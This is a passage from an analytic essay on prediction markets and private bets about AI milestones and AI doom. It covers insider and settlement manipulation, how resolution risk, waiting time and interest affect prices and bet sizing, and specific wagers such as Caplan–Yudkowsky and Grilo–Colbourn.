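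Insiders can also drive away other traders. Suppose a share has a 50% chance of paying a dollar, one order in five comes from an insider who knows the ruling, and everyone else buys or sells at random. To break even, a dealer who can't tell them apart has to sell shares at 60 cents and buy them at 40. An outsider who has studied the evidence and values the share at 55 cents then won't trade, so the price will reflect what the insider knows but not what the outsider worked out. An outsider also has less reason to pay for a test if an insider will probably have moved the price before the result comes in.

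The case for letting insiders bet looks weak for product launches. The bets on OpenAI's browser gave the public at most 40 hours' notice of something it was about to learn anyway. Early news of a hidden capability would be more useful, but an engineer has little reason to bet on one unless she expects it to become public before the bet's deadline.

### Changing the answer

Some traders can profit by changing the outcome they bet on, not just by learning it early as insiders do. Until recently, researchers found little reason to worry about manipulation in prediction markets, because a trader who pushes a price away from the truth gives others an easy profit for pushing it back. Others lose that incentive if the trader can change the outcome, because the manipulated price then turns out to be right.

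In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found evidence of such manipulation in a Polymarket contract on bitcoin. The contract, which launched on 12 February 2026, pays $1 if bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute period is at least as high as it was at the start. It originally settled on a single reading of a feed that combines prices from many exchanges. Someone who held the contract could therefore buy or sell bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to push the price above or below its starting level.

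The three researchers, from Stanford and Singapore Management University, looked at trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the contract launched, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The rise was nearly four times as large in periods when the contract was close to even odds, when a small price change is most likely to affect the outcome. In those periods, about a quarter of the price movement had reversed ten seconds later, whereas real news would have moved the price for longer.

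They then singled out about 1,600 periods with unusually heavy last-second trading. A side with a 90% to 100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time in ordinary periods, but 34% of the time when the heavy trading ran against it. Among contracts close to even, the less favoured side won 65% of the time when the trading supported it and 41% otherwise.

On those last figures, a push that raises the chance of winning from 41% to 65% adds 24 cents to the value of each contract, the same as the test added to each of Ana's shares. Someone with 10,000 contracts would gain by pushing as long as it cost less than $2,400. A push can be as profitable for a trader as a test, though only a test produces information about the world.

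Dai and colleagues identified 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods, when ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and broke even the rest of the time. The researchers picked the accounts by their profits, so some may have been lucky. The trading on Binance is stronger evidence because the researchers could measure it without knowing who had won.

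The most persuasive evidence is that the unusual trading largely disappeared after Polymarket changed the rules. From 14 August, it settled the contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect. The researchers identified 921 suspicious accounts from the 79 days before the change, when those accounts made $7.4 million. In the 79 days after it, they made $8,000. Lucky traders would also have done worse in the second period, but luck wouldn't explain why the last-second trading on Binance stopped too. Longer contracts gave some protection even without averaging. When Polymarket's 15-minute contracts closed, last-second trading rose by only about 7%, and the price didn't reverse afterwards.

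US law already requires a regulated exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". For an AI contract, that depends on who can change the number or announcement that settles it:

| What settles the contract | Who could change it | Is a brief change enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's market value at one day's close | Anyone who trades its shares | Yes |
| The Chatbot Arena ranking at noon on one day | Voters and developers | Yes |
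| A model's release date | The developer | Yes, one launch settles it |
| A score from an olympiad's own graders | The graders | No, they can check it again |
| A computer-checked proof | Nobody, once it is public | No |

Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* most resembles the bitcoin contract. It divides the possible valuations into $250 billion bands, and traders have favoured $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. If it settles on a single closing share price and that price is near the edge of a band, someone holding the contract could try to push the price into the next band. But the contract had drawn only $319,365 in trades, and moving the share price of such a large company would probably cost far more than anyone could win. It also settles only once, whereas the bitcoin contract gave traders a new chance to move the price every five minutes.

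Chatbot Arena is probably more vulnerable, because its ranking depends on votes that people cast for free. If two companies are almost level on 31 December, a trader who recognises one model's style could vote for it repeatedly before noon. No study has shown anyone doing this to win a bet. Settling bets on the average ranking over December would make a last-minute rush of votes much less useful, as averaging did for bitcoin. But a developer could still enter a model tuned to please voters, and that model could stay at the top all month.

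## Choosing among bets that are checked differently

People may offer several bets on one milestone, each with its own price, wording and payment date. The best bet isn't always the one whose price is furthest from the bettor's own probability. Suppose Ana still gives the robot cook a 60% chance of existing by the deadline, and finds three bets, A, B and C, that each pay $1 on Yes. None of them can resolve Yes by mistake. The deadline is a few weeks away, and A and B pay soon after it. C pays two years later, because its resolver waits for a journal to review the evidence. Ana can earn 5% a year elsewhere, so she divides C's expected payout by 1.05².

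| Bet | Price of Yes | *v* | Chance of a Yes | Value today | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50¢ | 0.90 | 54% | 54¢ | +8% |
| B | 20¢ | 0.30 | 18% | 18¢ | −10% |
| C | 50¢ | 0.95 | 57% | 51.7¢ | +3.4% |

B's Yes share is the only one in the table that loses money, even though it costs just 20 cents and the chance of a robot is 60%. A No share in B costs 80 cents and is worth 82, a gain of 2.5%. It pays if there is no robot (40%) or if there is one and nobody verifies it (42%). So Ana again has reason to bet No on a milestone she expects. A commenter on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* thought bets on Metaculus' AGI question similarly favour people who expect AGI late, because the question is ambiguous and might never resolve. The commenter also saw the opposite risk, that a system well short of AGI might meet the criteria.

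Small changes in *v* can reverse the choice, especially when shares are cheap:

| *v* for bet B | Yes at 20¢ | No at 80¢ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −70% | +17.5% |
| 0.2 | −40% | +10% |
| 0.3 | −10% | +2.5% |
| 0.4 | +20% | −5% |
| 0.5 | +50% | −12.5% |

Both sides of bet B break even when *v* is one third. B's Yes share beats bet A when *v* is above 0.36, and its No share beats A when *v* is below about 0.23. Bet A makes money only if its own *v* is above 0.83, and it is worse than C if that *v* is below 0.86. If B took more than six months to pay, the 2.5% gain on No would be less than Ana could earn in interest, and she should take neither side.

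Ana can also combine the bets. Suppose any evidence that satisfied B would satisfy A as well. If she buys A's Yes for 50 cents and B's No for 80, at least one of them will pay $1. Both will pay if somebody verifies the robot well enough for A but not for B, which has a 36% chance, so the pair is worth $1.36 on average. It costs $1.30, so she can't lose more than 30 cents. The AI results at the 2025 olympiad appear to have split two markets this way, meeting Manifold's looser terms but not Polymarket's, although Manifold's market used play money.

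### Several bets with one evaluator

If Ana has $1,000 and is as cautious as the traders in the logarithmic model, she should put $80 (8%) into bet A. Gamblers call this way of sizing bets the Kelly criterion. For a single bet, only her average estimate of *v* matters.

She should stake less on each bet, however, if she holds several that share the same uncertainty. Suppose she finds ten bets like A, on ten unrelated milestones. If ten separate laboratories check them, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing to publish, she should stake about $75 on each bet, or $750 in all. Now suppose one laboratory checks all ten milestones and has a 10% chance of closing before it publishes anything. Each bet still has a 54% chance of paying, and her expected gain is still 8%, but she should stake only about $31 on each, because she would lose all ten bets if the laboratory closed. Bets on different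 AI abilities can therefore carry much the same risk if they rely on one leaderboard or evaluator.

### Waiting for the money

Early in 2022, a trader bet Manifold's main olympiad market down from 58% to 40%. The trader thought the bet was excellent value but complained that it would mostly lock up money, since the market had almost four years to run.

Waiting affects real-money prices too. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, No shares cost about 96 cents. A buyer was almost certain to make 4.2%, but had to wait most of a year. Gebele and Matthes treat such a price as the probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. They estimated the discount from shares that had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and had no large reversal later. Depending on the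 method, traders required an average return of 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year. These figures may be somewhat high, because traders may still have slightly doubted the outcomes.

Since the prices of Yes and No shares sum to a dollar, a discount on No makes Yes too expensive. A trader who wants 4% a year will pay at most 82 cents for a No share that is certain to pay a dollar in five years. If everyone wants that return, nobody will correct a Yes price of 18 cents, even for an impossible milestone. A low Yes price on a distant AI milestone is therefore weak evidence that anyone expects it to happen.

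The wait also keeps people with moderate views out of the market. Suppose Ana gives a five-year question a 30% chance of a Yes ruling and can earn 5% a year elsewhere. She would buy Yes below 23.5 cents, and No only if Yes cost more than 45 cents. Between those prices she wouldn't trade, so the price wouldn't reflect her opinion.

Traders demand a higher return when they have other uses for their cash. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* points out that as late as June 2024, Polymarket gave the Democrats a 6.5% chance of winning Kentucky, when the real chance was closer to 1%. Traders were passing up a fairly safe return of 16% a year to keep money free for other bets.

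Kalshi's remedy is to pay interest on customers' money, including money in open contracts. Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* welcomes this because bettors can otherwise profit only at one another's expense, whereas people who hold a broad range of company shares make money on average just by waiting. Polymarket has offered 4% a year on some long-running positions, but its 13 eligible events cover elections, political leaders and a ceasefire, and none concerns AI. In an example from *Guesstimate for prediction market returns*, a trader buys a share for 90 cents with 200 days to run and believes it has a 95% chance of paying out. The 4% reward raises the trader's expected growth rate from 10.3% to 14.6% a year.

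Some Polymarket events with several possible winners let traders take out some of their money before the market resolves. In a three-way market on which company will have the best AI model, a trader with one No share in each of two companies could exchange them for a dollar and a Yes share in the third. The total payout would be the same, but the trader would get the dollar immediately. This doesn't work for a bet on whether AI will reach a single milestone, because there is no third outcome.

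Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) lets traders borrow play money up to their entire net worth at 0.03% interest a day, with a limit of 5% of net worth on any one market. The interest comes to about 24% over two years. Bet C's expected payout is 14% above its price, so a trader who borrowed to buy it would expect to lose.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues for paying interest instead of offering loans, because a loan never covers the full cost of a bet, whereas interest can keep a fair bet fair despite the wait. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) replies that good traders expect to earn more by betting elsewhere than from interest. Both points seem right. Interest can make an ordinary saver willing to hold a five-year share, but a very good forecaster may still prefer questions that resolve next month.

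A private bet can end early by agreement. Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Tamay's Shortform*, proposed the procedure behind the renewable contracts that he and Barnett offered. Suppose Ana bets Ben at even odds that a distant milestone will be reached. After five years, each privately tells an intermediary how likely they now think it is. If Ana says 80% and Ben says 60%, the average is 70%, which is 20 points above the 50% implied by even odds. Either can then end the bet, in which case Ben pays Ana 20 cents for each dollar in the pot. To discourage lying, each must accept further bets at the odds they reported.

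Nobody has to run a test, but one commenter noted that the payment may not reflect any new evidence. If Ana had believed 90% all along and Ben 40%, the average would be 65%, and Ben would owe 15 cents on the dollar although neither had learned anything. Another commenter asked why an opponent who was already weighing the evidence badly would get closer to the truth without a test, and recommended betting on nearer outcomes.

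### Promises and deposits

Suppose Ana and Ben make bet C privately, each risking 50 cents for every dollar in the pot. If they deposit the money, Ana's expected gain is 1.7 cents in today's money. If they promise to pay instead, she can invest her 50 cents in the meantime, and her expected gain is 6.3 cents if Ben is certain to pay. She should prefer the promise if she thinks he is at least 82% likely to pay.

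When a bet runs for many years, the investment returns lost by depositing the stake can exceed the winnings. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* assumes that stakes on the Long Now Foundation's site earn 3% a year, against 7% in the stock market. The site allows only even odds, so a donor would need a 54% chance of winning to beat the stock market over two years, 73% over ten and 99% over 18. In a longer bet, such as Kurzweil and Kapor's 27-year one, even a donor certain to win would raise more for charity by investing the stake in the stock market.

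Five people made a much larger bet in August 2026, relying on one another's reputations instead of a deposit. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. They risk $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, which implies a 20% chance that they win. The bettors will adjust the payments for inflation.

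A government agency publishes the growth figures anyway, so *v* is close to 1. If the agency abandons the series, a neutral arbiter will decide. But fast growth from any cause would count, so the bettors traded a condition about AI for one that is easy to check.

The 20% may also differ from what the bettors believe, because money can be more useful in one outcome than in the other. Someone who would value a dollar half as much in such a rich country would have to put the chance of fast growth at 33% or more to take the optimists' side. Someone who expected to lose their job to AI, and would then value a dollar twice as much, would need to put it at only 11%.

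The economist Bryan Caplan has bet Barnett about whether an AI can do well on his exams. Caplan's *AI Bet!* requires him to run the test himself, by giving his six most recent midterms to an AI by 30 January 2029. Barnett also has a bet with Ted Sanders that runs until 2043, which Caplan describes in *Explosive Growth Bet*. It resolves Yes if either world output or energy use jumps more than 30% above its previous peak, so it could still resolve Yes if there were a problem with one set of statistics.

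Caplan himself judges the bet he describes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan finds it plausible that the world economy has met at least one of several conditions by the end of 2044. Caplan can consider changes that official statistics miss, but Karnofsky has to trust Caplan's judgement as well as his willingness to pay.

### Bets on the end of the world

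Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't collect on a bet if they are right. Christiano ran into this problem when he and Yudkowsky were looking for something to bet on. He gave a 25% chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky gave lower odds that such growth would come before the end of the world. But Yudkowsky could win only in 2045, or when the end looked so close that there was no time left for four years of growth. Christiano admitted that it would be hard for Yudkowsky to win earlier unless the world ended.

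Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided the problem by having the optimist, Caplan, pay first. He paid $100 in January 2017 (Caplan, 2017), and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface then. If Caplan dies first, his heirs collect. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir has to pay, provided the heir inherited more than $200 from him.

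At face value, Yudkowsky breaks even if the world has a 50% chance of ending. But any borrower benefits in the same way if the world ends, as the economist Scott Sumner pointed out by asking whether he would still have to repay his mortgage. Caplan's $100 would also grow to $200 in 13 years at a real interest rate of 5.5%, so he described the deal as mainly a bet that rates would stay below that. If he would otherwise have saved the money, the chance of doom does not affect his decision, because he could use neither the savings nor the winnings if the world ended. Yudkowsky had once proposed a market with similar payments in gold, and Hanson objected that its prices would just reproduce interest rates.

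Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay. If there is only a 90% chance that Yudkowsky will, Caplan's expected return falls to 4.6% a year. One commenter thought the bet's value depended most on whether both sides would remember it in 2030 and bother to settle. Yudkowsky warned readers that the bet did not necessarily represent a firm belief. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted to use Caplan's record to save the world.

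A larger bet raises the same doubts about what such a deal shows. In 2024 Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Greg Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 plus inflation, according to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. That is a real interest rate of about 21% a year.

Several commenters asked why Colbourn didn't take out a loan instead. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, and that loans backed by his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year. At that rate he would have owed about €14,200. He also wanted to show publicly how serious he was, expected his investments to more than double, and thought PauseAI could do much more with the money in 2024 than at the end of 2027. Readers therefore can't infer how likely he thinks doom is from his accepting 21%. He stated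 that separately, putting his chance of not having to repay at about 50%.

Grilo needed to get back 60% of the promised amount to match the stock market, and expected 90%. Colbourn couldn't easily guarantee repayment. He had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce a contract against his house, and a deposit would defeat the purpose of the bet, because someone who locks up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend before the end of the world. Econlib (2012) had identified trustworthiness as the main obstacle to such bets and suggested that insurers could guarantee them up to the bettor's net worth. But a bettor with enough wealth to cover the bet could often sell something and spend the proceeds instead.

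In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a new deal in which he pays Colbourn $250 now and Colbourn repays $500 plus inflation in 2030. He adds that people who really expected AI to kill them would borrow massively to enjoy their last years. A simple calculation supports only part of this. Suppose Ana plans to spend $50,000 before 2030 and $50,000 afterwards, can borrow on Caplan's terms, and is as cautious about money as before. If she put the chance of doom at 50%, she would borrow nothing. At 75% she would borrow $10,000, and at 90% about $18,000, which would still leave her nearly $14,000 to spend after 2030 if she survived.

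Cheap credit makes Caplan's argument stronger. If Ana had to repay only $1.20 for each dollar, a 50% chance of doom would justify borrowing about $11,000. A worried person who turns down such a loan may be less certain than they sound, or they may care about leaving money to others or doubt that they would much enjoy spending the loan quickly.

### An AI crash, and three reasons to bet

Remmelt and Marcus have bet on whether the AI market will crash by the end of 2026. (This Marcus is a trader and forecaster, not Gary Marcus.) Remmelt risks $5,000 to win $25,000, which implies a 17% chance of a crash. He wins if at least two of three things happen:

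- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's revenue from data centres falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter before the bet ends.

These conditions differ from what Remmelt expects. He thinks a crash is likely by 2029, and that investors may well pull out while customers keep paying for subscriptions. He had suggested measuring investment directly, by counting venture capital deals, but Marcus wanted to exclude declines caused by interest rates, tariffs or the wider market. They also considered Anthropic's valuation, but Remmelt worried that its executives would avoid selling shares at a lower price unless they had to. They settled on revenue because they could check it from public reports.

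The compromise makes *v* high for a collapse in sales, but low for the crash that Remmelt considers most plausible. If investors fled in 2026 but customers stayed, he would lose $5,000 despite being right about the industry. The bet could also resolve Yes without a general crash. Marcus put Remmelt's chance of winning at about 4%, mostly to allow for events such as fraud or turmoil inside one of the companies. Remmelt put it at about 25%. By their own estimates, Remmelt expects to gain $2,500 and Marcus $3,800.

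Marcus is betting for profit, so the mismatch between the bet's wording and the underlying dispute needn't bother him as long as the odds allow for it. It matters more to Remmelt, who calls his side a hedge. If AI companies crash, he plans to give his winnings to someone who would organise communities to resist the companies while they are weak. But a crash in investment alone, or one in 2028, would leave him without the money when he wanted to spend it.

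The same difference affects Ana's three bets. If she only wants to make money, A offers the best return, and B's No share is also worth buying. But suppose she is a cook who will lose her job if the robot exists. A's Yes share would pay in 90% of the cases in which she lost her job, while C would pay two years late. B's No share would be a poor hedge, because it is certain to pay if there is no robot and she keeps her job. She might reasonably pay 58 cents for an A share worth 54, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

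If she wants to settle an argument with Ben, she should consider how much they would learn from each ruling. A No on bet A would lower her estimate of the robot's chance from 60% to 13%, but a No on bet B would lower it only to 51%, so they could go on arguing much as before.
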